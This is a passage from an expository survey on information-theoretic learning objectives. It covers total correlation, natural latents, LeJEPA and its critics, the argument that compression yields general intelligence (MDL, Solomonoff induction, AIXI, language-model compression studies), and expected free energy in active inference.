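The limit then applies to each term, not to the total. For example, a hundred perfect copies of a coin toss have a total correlation of 99 bits, but no term is larger than 1 bit. A thousand tosses are enough to certify about 90 of the 99 bits, although ln 1,000 is only 7 nats. The difficulty arises when single terms are large, as they can be for continuous latent variables. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) extends the ln N limit to estimates based on samples from both distributions, such as the FactorVAE discriminator's estimate of TC(Z). A large estimate from the discriminator may be correct, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

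McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as a difference between two entropies. They fit a model for each entropy, and the model's average log loss on new data is an upper bound on that entropy. Upper bounds on entropy don't have the ln N problem. But the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information, so the method gives realistic estimates without guaranteeing a bound.

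Total correlation sometimes allows a guarantee as well. The bound that connects CorEx to the VAE is Σ H(Xᵢ) − average F. For pixels with 256 brightness levels, the single-pixel entropies are easy to estimate, and average free energy on new images is an upper bound on the joint entropy. The difference can therefore be a trustworthy lower bound on total correlation even when it is far above ln N. The theorem limits only estimates that assume nothing about the variables, and here we know each pixel has only 256 possible values.

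### Natural latents

These results leave open whether every latent variable is just one of many equally good choices. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a latent variable is more than that. It describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to all observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knows his could work out hers.

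Her latent variable, Λ, has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the observed variables are independent once Λ is known.
- **Redundancy:** each observed variable is enough to determine Λ by itself.

Bob's latent variable only has to meet the first condition. With two observed variables, this means it must contain everything they share. Alice's latent variable can be worked out from either observation alone, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's must determine it.

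The conditions are also necessary. Bob can use the first observation as his latent variable, because once we know it, the two observations can't depend on each other. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so the first observation must determine her latent variable. By the same argument, the second observation must determine it too.

Both conditions can hold approximately. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observation, H(Λ | Xᵢ). The mediation error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which the observations are independent given Λ:

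mediation error = D( p(x, λ) ‖ p(λ) × p(x₁ | λ) × … × p(xₙ | λ) ) = TC(X | Λ)

An empty latent variable has only one value, so knowing it changes nothing and TC(X | Λ) equals TC(X). Total correlation is therefore the mediation error of an empty latent variable, and CorEx reduces this error. The forum post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that among latent variables that are computed from the data and have the same entropy, the one with the highest Σ I(Xᵢ; Λ) has both the lowest mediation error and the lowest total redundancy error. This sum is also the first part of the CorEx objective.

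For the three sensors, the errors in bits are:

| Latent variable | Mediation error | Largest redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.73 | 0 |
| Copy of the first sensor | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Majority vote | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| The coin's face | 0 | 0.47 |
| Record of all three readings | 0 | 1.27 |

Free energy and CorEx score the last two rows equally, but the redundancy condition favours the coin over the full record. This is because the full record contains each sensor's private errors, which can't be inferred from the other sensors.

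But even the coin's face is not a natural latent here. If Alice's latent variable is the face and Bob's is the first sensor, Bob has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the face. Wentworth and Lorell prove that with two observations, the uncertainty about Alice's latent variable given Bob's is at most the mediation error of Bob's plus twice the redundancy error of Alice's. For two single sensors, this bound is 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing about a 1-bit variable. With 18 sensors treated as two groups of nine, either group nearly always reveals the face, so the redundancy error falls to about 0.005 bits and the guarantee becomes very strong.

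Natural latents therefore tend to exist when large parts of a system each contain many measurements of the same thing. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable region gives a good estimate of the temperature, and distant regions are nearly independent once we know it. Likewise, two batches of 500 rolls of a die each give a good estimate of its bias, and the batches are independent once we know it. Wentworth and Lorell say that a natural latent does not always exist, and their examples don't show how common they are. An exact natural latent requires some function of the first observation to equal some function of the second every time, which noise usually prevents. The exclusive-or triple doesn't have even an approximate natural latent, because explaining its dependence takes 2 bits and no single variable gives any information about either of the other two.

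The guarantee also requires Bob's model to explain the dependence with a latent variable, so it does not cover a decoder that predicts each sensor from the earlier ones without a latent variable. The guarantee covers what information the latent variable contains, but not how that information is arranged. If position and brightness together form a natural latent, so do their two 45-degree mixtures, since each pair determines the other.

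### Predicting in representation space

Recent work on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, has also produced guarantees about the arrangement. A JEPA receives two related views, such as two crops of a photograph or two frames of a video, and learns to predict the representation of one from that of the other. It has no decoder, so it doesn't need to use capacity on details such as the exact texture of grass.

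Without a decoder, however, the encoder can make prediction trivially easy by giving every input the same representation. Earlier systems prevented this collapse with a collection of training tricks. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced the tricks with a single penalty called SIGReg, so that the loss has two parts:

1. The alignment term is the squared distance between the representations of different views of the same thing.
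2. SIGReg projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and measures how far each projection is from a standard bell curve.

If every projection is a standard bell curve, the representations follow an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud with the same spread in all directions. Its coordinates are independent, so TC(Z) is zero. LeJEPA therefore requires its latent variables to be independent, as CorEx does, but it uses agreement between views instead of explaining the inputs.

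Balestriero and LeCun chose this target because nobody knows the later tasks in advance. They show that if a representation varies more in some directions than in others, there is always some task on which a linear classifier with a standard penalty on its weights will have a larger bias. In practice, a large LeJEPA model reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier. They also found that the training loss closely tracked this accuracy, which would let people pick good models without labels, something Locatello and colleagues could not do with VAEs.

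Alignment alone does not determine how the representation is arranged. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that when a JEPA with a learned predictor makes no errors, applying any invertible linear map to its representation and changing the predictor to match works equally well. Klindt and colleagues proved that the Gaussian requirement removes most of this freedom when the true latent variables are independent Gaussians, each with the same correlation ρ between views. The best possible LeJEPA encoder then recovers these variables exactly, except for a rotation or reflection.

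The proof uses the fact that nonlinear features are harder to predict. If ρ is 0.9, a feature that is linear in the latent variables has a correlation of 0.9 between views, a purely quadratic one 0.81, and a purely cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the views agree less. The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the pairs of views provide extra information. The remaining ambiguity is a rotation, as in the example where position and brightness change at the same rate.

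Klindt and colleagues show that a planner that scores plans by distance would choose the same actions in the rotated space as in the true one. But a rotation does matter to someone who wants one variable for position and another for brightness. *DSReg* (2026) attempts to recover the individual latent variables. *SplitJEPA* (2026) aims to separate the latent variables that stay the same between views from those that change, and finds that this requires sufficiently varied pairs.

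The Gaussian assumption is more restrictive. Klindt and colleagues also proved that among worlds with independent latent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones allow this kind of linear recovery. Their experimental results were consistent with this. In simulations with up to 2,048 Gaussian latent variables, a linear readout recovered more than 99.9% of the variance. They then trained an encoder on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, the angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the representation. When the arm was pursuing goals, the figure never exceeded 50%, although a linear readout of the representation still recovered up to about 80% of the variance in each angle. The goal-directed data broke several assumptions at once, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the data being non-Gaussian.

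Angles don't fit the Gaussian assumption because they wrap around. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to latent variables that lie on curved surfaces, such as a sphere of viewing directions or the doughnut-shaped space formed by two joint angles.

### Is the Gaussian target right?

The theorem of Klindt and colleagues applies to encoders that have met the Gaussian requirement. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) shows that SIGReg is often unable to detect whether an encoder has met it. Das and Chaudhari searched for collapsed batches of 256 representations that used only 32 of their 64 dimensions, and 90% of these passed SIGReg's test for being Gaussian. Larger batches made the test stricter, but more random directions did not. In a small batch, chance variation hides differences in spread between directions. Representations from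 actual LeJEPA training also used far fewer dimensions than were available.

They argue, moreover, that a stricter test would aim at the wrong target. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of a representation is independent of its direction. But when an image is ambiguous, its views tend to point in different directions, and the alignment term can reduce this disagreement by making those representations shorter. Length then depends on what the image shows. Das and Chaudhari compared three penalties on ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet:

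| Penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9% |
| A stricter Gaussian penalty | 80.0% |
| The same, without requiring length and direction to be independent | 81.0% |

Dropping part of the target helped more than enforcing it more strictly did. On the full ImageNet, the paper's final version, PolarReg, matched LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and ended 1.8 points higher. The paper doesn't dispute the mathematical argument for isotropic representations, but that argument concerns the worst possible task, and the tasks people care about are rarely the worst case. LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet-100 also varied by up to 7.7 points with the weight given to SIGReg, so someone still has to choose that weight well.

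An encoder can pass the Gaussian test, as it can achieve low total correlation, by ignoring its input and producing random noise. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) proves that, for text, SIGReg can fall to zero while the representations of a context and its continuation share almost no information. Only the alignment term prevents this, and it can conflict with SIGReg.

Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, constructed cases in which the Gaussian term outweighs the alignment term. In one, the views are pictures of 513 possible scenes, two of which make up half the data, and each picture also has random details that its other views don't share. An encoder that represents only the scene has perfect alignment, but its outputs fall on just 513 points, with half the outputs on two of them, which is far from Gaussian. Its total loss is 2.18. An encoder that represents only the random details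 has poor alignment but fits the Gaussian much better, and its loss is 1.27. Neither encoder is the best possible, but Xu proves that every best encoder keeps some of the random details. The proof guarantees only a tiny amount, at least 0.015% of the variance, and the example is artificial. Still, it shows that well-chosen views and a perfectly optimised loss are not enough to remove irrelevant detail.

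Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the task. In another of Xu's experiments, a system had to predict a word-like token from a noisy copy of a learned representation. The token depended on the scene and, more strongly, on a detail that differed between views. An encoder trained to make the views agree represented the scene much more accurately than one trained to predict the next token, but it predicted the token less well, with an average surprise of 0.67 nats compared with 0.39. When Xu made the token depend only on the scene, the first encoder did slightly better, by 0.02 nats.

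## Why would compression and prediction produce general intelligence?

In Xu's experiments, whether a detail was worth keeping depended on the task. A learner that has no task yet needs some other reason to expect that a good score will be useful later. People who hope for general intelligence from these objectives usually rely on an argument about compression. Both objectives measure compression: total correlation is the number of bits that a joint code saves over separate codes, and free energy is the length of a code. The argument runs roughly as follows:

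1. A system that predicts data well can compress them well, and vice versa.
2. To compress varied data well, a system has to find the regularities that produced them.
3. Those regularities are useful for many tasks, including ones the system never trained on.
4. A system that does well on many unfamiliar tasks is generally intelligent.
5. Therefore, a system that compresses varied enough data well enough will be generally intelligent.

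Only premise 1 is a theorem. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical claims, and premise 4 is a definition that some researchers reject.

In support of premise 2, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A detective novel names the murderer near the end, and a model that can predict the name must have inferred who did it. If there are ten suspects, a model that gives each the same probability needs 3.3 bits to encode the name, while one that gives the right suspect a 90% probability needs 0.15 bits.

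### Why a predictor is a compressor

As in the earlier coding examples, an outcome to which a model gives probability p ideally costs −log₂ p bits. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any predictor into a compressor that comes within two bits of the ideal length for a whole message. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe the procedure, which we can apply to a reading of heads, heads, tails from the three sensors:

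1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1. The first sensor shows heads half the time, so heads gets the lower half, from 0 to 0.5.
2. After one heads, the second sensor shows heads 82% of the time. Heads therefore gets the lower 82% of the current interval, from 0 to 0.41.
3. After two heads, the third sensor shows tails 11% of the time. Tails gets the top 11%, from 0.365 to 0.41.
4. Send enough binary digits to pick out a range inside the final interval. The digits 01100 cover the range from 0.375 to 0.406, so five bits are enough.

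The final interval is 0.045 wide, which is the probability of the whole reading, so the ideal code length is 4.47 bits. The receiver runs the same model and makes the same splits to recover the reading. With a long message, rounding to a whole number of bits hardly matters, and, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), compression then depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions.

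A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding the letter "a" to a file makes the compressed version 2 bits longer and adding "b" makes it 5 bits longer, the compressor implicitly treats "a" as eight times as likely as "b". Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, as a predictor to complete half-finished photographs. The results were mostly noise, but they show that the equivalence holds for bad predictors as well as good ones.

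### Counting the cost of the model

A compressor could cheat by storing the data inside the model. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, prevents this by charging for the model too:

total length = L(model) − log₂ p(data | model)

For the sensors, a model with a hidden coin saves 0.73 bits per toss compared with a model of three unrelated coins. If the hidden-coin model takes 100 more bits to describe, the combined length of model and data is shorter from the 137th toss onwards. A model that lists the readings needs no extra bits for the data, but its own description grows with every toss, so it never shortens the total. The free energy of a variational autoencoder includes the bits needed to describe the latent variables but not the decoder's weights, so it is only part of a full description length.

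Kolmogorov complexity takes the same idea to its limit. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data and then halts. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a predictor. It averages the predictions of every program that can make any, and gives a program q of length ℓ(q) bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)):

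S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

The sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms. Taking logarithms therefore gives a guarantee:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

Suppose a 1,000-bit program describes the coin and its sensors correctly. Solomonoff's predictor will need at most 1,000 bits more in total than that program, however long the tosses continue. Over a million tosses, that is at most 0.001 bits per toss. The same holds for every other computable predictor, so none has a lasting advantage. The guarantee covers only the predictions, not whether anything inside the predictor corresponds to a coin.

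No computer can run this predictor exactly. Some programs run for a very long time before they produce output, others never output any, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will halt. We can run more and more programs and add up their contributions to get an estimate that rises towards S(x), but we never know how far below S(x) it still is.

Prediction alone doesn't determine which actions to take. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory to define an ideal agent, now known as AIXI. AIXI uses programs to model possible environments, which receive actions and return observations and rewards. It gives shorter programs more weight and discards those that conflict with its experience. It then chooses the action with the highest expected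 future reward, assuming that it will choose later actions the same way.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gives "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but these are weaker than the guarantee for prediction. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) says that partial proofs support them, and *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) says that the results are "not yet strong enough to allay all doubts". One difficulty is that an agent whose starting weights make exploration look disastrous may never explore, and so never discover its mistake. A predictor can recover from a bad start because it sees the next observation whatever it predicted.

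AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that we can approximate AIXI's mixture of environments from below, as with S(x), but not AIXI itself. Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, is limited to programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps, and takes time on the order of t × 2^l. When l is 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, 2^l is roughly 10³⁰¹.

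The theory therefore supports the claim that near-perfect prediction would be enough for very capable behaviour, given unlimited computation and a reward from outside. It doesn't establish whether a neural network that predicts fairly well will also be capable.

### Language models as the largest test

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Pretraining reduces the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens). The model has no latent variables in the sense used here, so it can't have wrong beliefs about them, and its free energy equals surprise. The pretraining loss is therefore the simplest case of free energy. The decoder that predicted each of the coin's sensors from the earlier ones was a tiny model of the same kind.

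For text, as for the sensors, total correlation is the gap between the loss of a model that treats the tokens as unrelated and a perfect model's loss. Everything a language model learns beyond token frequencies is therefore dependence between tokens. Unlike CorEx, a language model captures this dependence without latent variables, so its success is evidence for compression in general, not for any particular kind of factor.

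Delétang and colleagues tested how far this compression extends beyond text. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained mostly on text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
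| LZMA2 (general) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting its weights | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. Chinchilla compressed the data more than the four ordinary compressors did, even though it could use only 2,048 bytes at a time and they could use the whole file. Its weights stayed fixed, so it must have picked up the statistics of images and speech from the bytes it had just processed. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images and speech, because a byte takes many bits to encode when the model confidently predicts a different one.

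The last row applies the MDL rule. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, far more than it could save by compressing one gigabyte of data. It would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of Wikipedia-like text before its weights and compressed output together took up less space than LZMA2's output.

At Chinchilla's rate on Wikipedia, a detective novel of 500,000 characters takes about 330,000 bits to encode. Working out who the murderer is saves about 3 bits, or 0.001%. Most of the loss comes from ordinary word choice, so two models can have almost the same average loss even if only one of them can solve the crime.

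Compression predicts benchmark scores well. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 models on 12 benchmarks for knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area, they measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent text of the same kind, such as new code from GitHub. The correlation between bits per character and the average score was about −0.95 in each area. Across all three areas it was −0.93, and scores typically fell within about 3 points of a straight line.

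The correlation depended on the kind of text. It was much weaker between compression of web pages and mathematics scores, and between compression of code and general knowledge scores. For mathematics problems that a model could solve by writing programs, compression of a mix of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than compression of either alone. This suggests that compressing a body of text well goes with skill at tasks similar to that text, which is a weaker claim than premise 3. The study also can't show that better compression caused higher scores, since larger models with more training data tend to do better on both.

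Benchmark scores can also rise without better compression. Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics results because those models had probably seen benchmark questions in training. All three scored higher than their compression predicted. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) explains that measured compression depends on both the loss per token and the number of tokens needed for the text. A loss of 3 bits per token is 0.75 bits per character if tokens average four characters, but 1 bit per character if they average three.

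### What reinforcement learning adds

Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no training after pretraining, because fine-tuned models no longer model arbitrary text. Excluding fine-tuned models matters more now because the leading models of 2025 and 2026 have had extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining. In a typical version, the model attempts a problem several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

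Training a model to give correct answers can make it more useful but worse at compression. Suppose 30% of the answers to some question on the web are right and the rest all make the same mistake. The best compressor gives the right answer a probability of 30% and needs an average of 0.88 bits to encode each answer. A model trained to be correct might give the right answer 99% and the mistake 1%, and would then need an average of 4.7 bits per answer on the same web pages.

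In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a pretrained model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Results like this undermine the belief, which Huang and colleagues described as common in 2024, that models acquire their intelligence in pretraining and change little afterwards.

Pretraining still does much of the work. A pass-or-fail score carries at most 1 bit of information per attempt, and only about 0.01 bits if one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Reinforcement learning is therefore slow unless the model already succeeds fairly often. Many methods also penalise the model for moving far from its pretrained predictions, so that the quantity they minimise is:

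F = average under q of [−log p₀(y) − r(y)/β] − H(q)

Here p₀(y) is the pretrained model's probability for an answer y, q is the new model's distribution over answers, r(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of a free energy, with reward where evidence usually appears. At its minimum, an answer that the pretrained model would never give still has a probability of zero. The formula doesn't determine the reward, so someone has to supply it, as with AIXI.

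Reinforcement learning can also produce its own data. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules and from games against itself, with no human games to compress.

### Good predictions without the underlying law

Premise 2 holds that good compression requires finding the regularities behind the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet stays where it is.

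They then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. They trained it a little further to predict forces, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One depended only on the cosine of a cosine. When the predictions came from a simple method that received the true masses and positions, the program found the correct law every time.

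A lack of information in the orbits doesn't seem to explain the poor results. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, but Vafa and colleagues supplied two true force values from each test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. The results were no better in simulations of two bodies with similar masses.

They also tried three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit and ten force values, and had to fill in the remaining force values. Most of the results were poor. This is weak evidence about language models, because there were only five orbits, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and all three models are now more than a year old.

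A model may instead learn the distinctions that matter for the next prediction and represent others less accurately, as happened with the board game Othello. Researchers trained transformers on lists of moves, and the models chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. When the researchers trained models of this kind to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the right set of next moves.

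*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the planetary failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead, added noise during training to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the model could see.

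| Positions visible | Variance in force recovered from the model | Variance in the ellipse's shape recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Given 100 positions, the model fitted an ellipse and followed it, much as Kepler did, but given only two, it had to work out the acceleration, as Newton's laws require. Fitting an ellipse gave better predictions because using many points reduces sensitivity to noise, so choosing by lowest error would have favored the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a model of the world but not sufficient.

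A defender of the compression argument can reply that premise 2 is about *varied* data. Ellipses summarize a data set of only orbits well, but if the data also included tides, falling stones and spacecraft, one law of gravitation would be shorter than a separate rule for each. This is plausible, but neither study tested it. Liu and colleagues also measured only what one can read out of the model, while Vafa and colleagues measured what the model relies on when it learns something new. The force representation might still fail Vafa and colleagues' stricter test.

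The Othello results also partly support premise 3. Vafa and colleagues gave models new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces. A transformer pretrained to predict moves got this right 95.6% of the time, even though its model of the board was incomplete. The same network without pretraining got it right 75.4% of the time.

### What limits on computation change

Finzi and colleagues accept that prediction and compression are equivalent, but argue that Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are the wrong measures for real learners because they ignore how much computation it takes to find a pattern. Suppose a secure random number generator turns a secret 128-bit key into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of 128 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is also small. But no practical learner can distinguish the output from a million random bits.

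Their alternative splits the description length in two. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, take the program P that minimises:

length of P + average of [−log₂ P(x)]

The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, or learnable structure. The second term is the randomness that remains for a learner with that much computing power. The data from the coin's sensors has very low epiplexity, because a short program describes it no matter how many tosses we record.

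Finzi and colleagues illustrated the difference with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that update according to a simple rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a row after 48 updates.

| Rule | Behaviour | Remaining randomness | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats itself | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks chaotic | High | Low |
| 54 | Forms patterns that move and collide | Medium | High |

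The three rules are about equally simple, and a computer with enough time could apply any of them exactly. A model that can't compute all 48 updates has to learn shortcuts, such as how the moving patterns in rule 54 collide. When Finzi and colleagues gave a model enough computing power to apply the rule step by step, the amount of structure it learned suddenly fell. Learners with limited computing power may therefore need concepts that Solomonoff's unlimited predictor might do without.

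Their chess experiment suggests that a lower loss doesn't always mean a better representation. They trained models on the same games in two formats, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Games with the board first were harder to predict, because the model had to work out how the position could have arisen. The model trained on them had a higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training, it matched the other model on chess puzzles and was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

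This revises premise 2 more than it refutes it. What a learner gains depends on how much structure it has to find to reach its loss, and we can't tell that from the loss alone. The amount of structure may also explain why models of text have become more general than models of images. In one set of small photographs, more than 99% of the information was unpredictable detail, and text had much more epiplexity. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the structure will suit a given task. The paper estimates epiplexity in two ways. The easier method typically gives values several times larger than the more rigorous one, although both rank data in mostly the same order.

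### Compression and human concepts

The most compact representation may also not be the most useful. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with results from classic psychology experiments on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. When they clustered each model's internal representations of the words, the clusters matched the human categories far better than chance. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, did as well as models a hundred times larger.

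The models were much worse at judging which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, but most models' judgments had a correlation below 0.2 with such ratings. Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories by the sum of the information needed to identify an item's cluster and the spread within clusters. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories. Models that scored better on this measure did not tend to score better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (the correlation was −0.20). Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that help them reason flexibly.

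This conflicts less with Huang and colleagues' result than it seems to, because the two papers measure different things. Huang and colleagues measured how many bits a model needs to reproduce text exactly. Shani and colleagues measured how neatly the representations of single words fall into groups, and grouping discards information. Their comparison also favours the models, because the clustering method selects groups with a small spread, which is half of the score, and the human categories weren't selected that way. The typicality result is more convincing, and it shows that good text prediction doesn't require word representations organised like human concepts. The study couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5, because it needed access to their internal representations.

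### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejects premise 4. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough data or built-in knowledge, so a high score doesn't show that it learns well. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns. A later system, CompressARC, attempts them by compressing each puzzle separately, without pretraining.

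This objection applies to measuring only the final loss, as Huang and colleagues did. But compression can also measure the speed of learning if we count the bits from the start. Suppose two learners begin by treating the coin's sensors as unrelated, which takes 3 bits per toss, and later discover the common cause, which reduces this to 2.27 bits. One needs 100 tosses to discover it and the other needs 10,000. Their final losses are equal, but the slower learner has used about 7,300 extra bits and the faster one 73. Solomonoff's guarantee also counts bits from the start, so it limits how many extra bits his predictor can use by learning slowly.

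The extra bits are the area between a learner's loss curve and its final loss, which Finzi and colleagues use as a rough estimate of epiplexity. A larger area suggests that there was more to learn if the same learner was trained on different data sets, but slower learning if different learners were trained on the same data. Learners' efficiency therefore has to be compared on the same data.

Chollet's demand that we account for prior knowledge is harder to meet. Chinchilla adapted to images within 2,048 bytes, but it had already trained on an enormous amount of text. The small transformer had trained only on Wikipedia and could not adapt at all. To compare fairly how efficiently they learn, we would have to count the knowledge Chinchilla gained in pretraining, and the size of its weights, 140 gigabytes, gives only an upper limit on how much that is.

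## How is free energy used to choose actions?

Active inference uses free energy to choose actions by adding a forecast of what each plan would lead to and a target distribution describing what the agent would like to observe. The agent then chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Hutter similarly turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent by adding decision theory and a reward.

An agent can't choose actions through perception alone. Suppose it knows that food is in one of two boxes, with equal odds. Its belief, 50% for each box, already matches the correct posterior, so its variational free energy, F, is as low as it can be. F scores a belief against observations the agent has already made, so it is the same whether the agent goes on to open the left box, open the right box or walk away. Champion, Bowman and colleagues also point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*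 that an agent can use inference to work out what state the world is probably in, but not what to do about it.

### Two forms of the same score

Let π be a plan, x a future observation, z the hidden state, q the agent's forecast and p* its target. One common form of expected free energy, G, is risk plus ambiguity:

G(π) = D( q(x | π) ‖ p*(x) ) + average of H(x | z)

Risk is the KL divergence of the predicted distribution of observations from the preferred one. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state, so it is high where the sensors are noisy.

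The other common form is minus information gain, minus preference satisfaction:

G(π) = −I(X; Z) − average of log p*(x)

Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. Preference satisfaction is the average log probability of the predicted observations under the target.

The two forms are equal. The risk is −H(X) minus the average of log p*(x), so adding the ambiguity, H(X | Z), gives H(X | Z) − H(X) minus the average of log p*(x). This is the information form, because the information gain is H(X) − H(X | Z).

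We can check this with the boxes. Suppose the target is a 90% probability of finding food and a 10% probability of finding an empty box. If the agent opens the left box, it predicts 50% for each outcome, so the risk is 0.51 nats. The ambiguity is zero, because the food's location determines what is in the box. In the information form, the average of −log p*(x) is 1.20 nats, and opening either box reveals where the food is, which provides 0.69 nats of information. The difference is 0.51 nats, the same as the sum of risk and ambiguity.

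Some papers measure risk over hidden states instead of observations. Champion and colleagues prove that risk over states is never lower than risk over observations, provided that the target and the forecast agree on how states produce observations. That condition limits which targets an agent can have. If a gauge is right only 60% of the time, no state of the tank will make it show "full" 80% of the time, so the agent can't target that rate. They also find that the version based on states has a published justification but can't produce the information form. The version based on observations produces every common form, but its only justification is intuitive appeal.

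### One decision cycle

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard cycle. Suppose the agent has just consulted a cue that points to the correct box 75% of the time, and the cue pointed to the left box.

1. The agent updates its beliefs by minimising variational free energy. Its belief that the food is on the left rises from 50% to 75%.
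2. It forecasts the observations that each plan would produce and computes G. Opening the left box scores 0.09 nats and opening the right box 1.19.
3. It gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(−G), which is 75% for left and 25% for right. (These match the beliefs only because of the target we chose.)
4. It takes the first action with the highest total probability across all plans, makes a new observation and starts again.

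Many agents multiply G by a precision setting before the third step and then draw an action at random. Raising the precision makes their choices less random, until they nearly always take the best-scoring action.

The second step takes the most computation. Four possible actions at each of 20 time steps give about a trillion plans, so practical agents have to search selectively.

### When is it worth looking first?

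Before the agent has consulted the cue, it can rest or consult the cue on its first move, and it must open a box on its second. It doesn't care what it sees on the first move, which adds the same constant to every plan, so we can leave that out. Consulting the cue takes effort, which we count as k nats. A perfect cue gives 0.69 nats of information about the food, and a cue that is right 75% of the time gives about 0.13.

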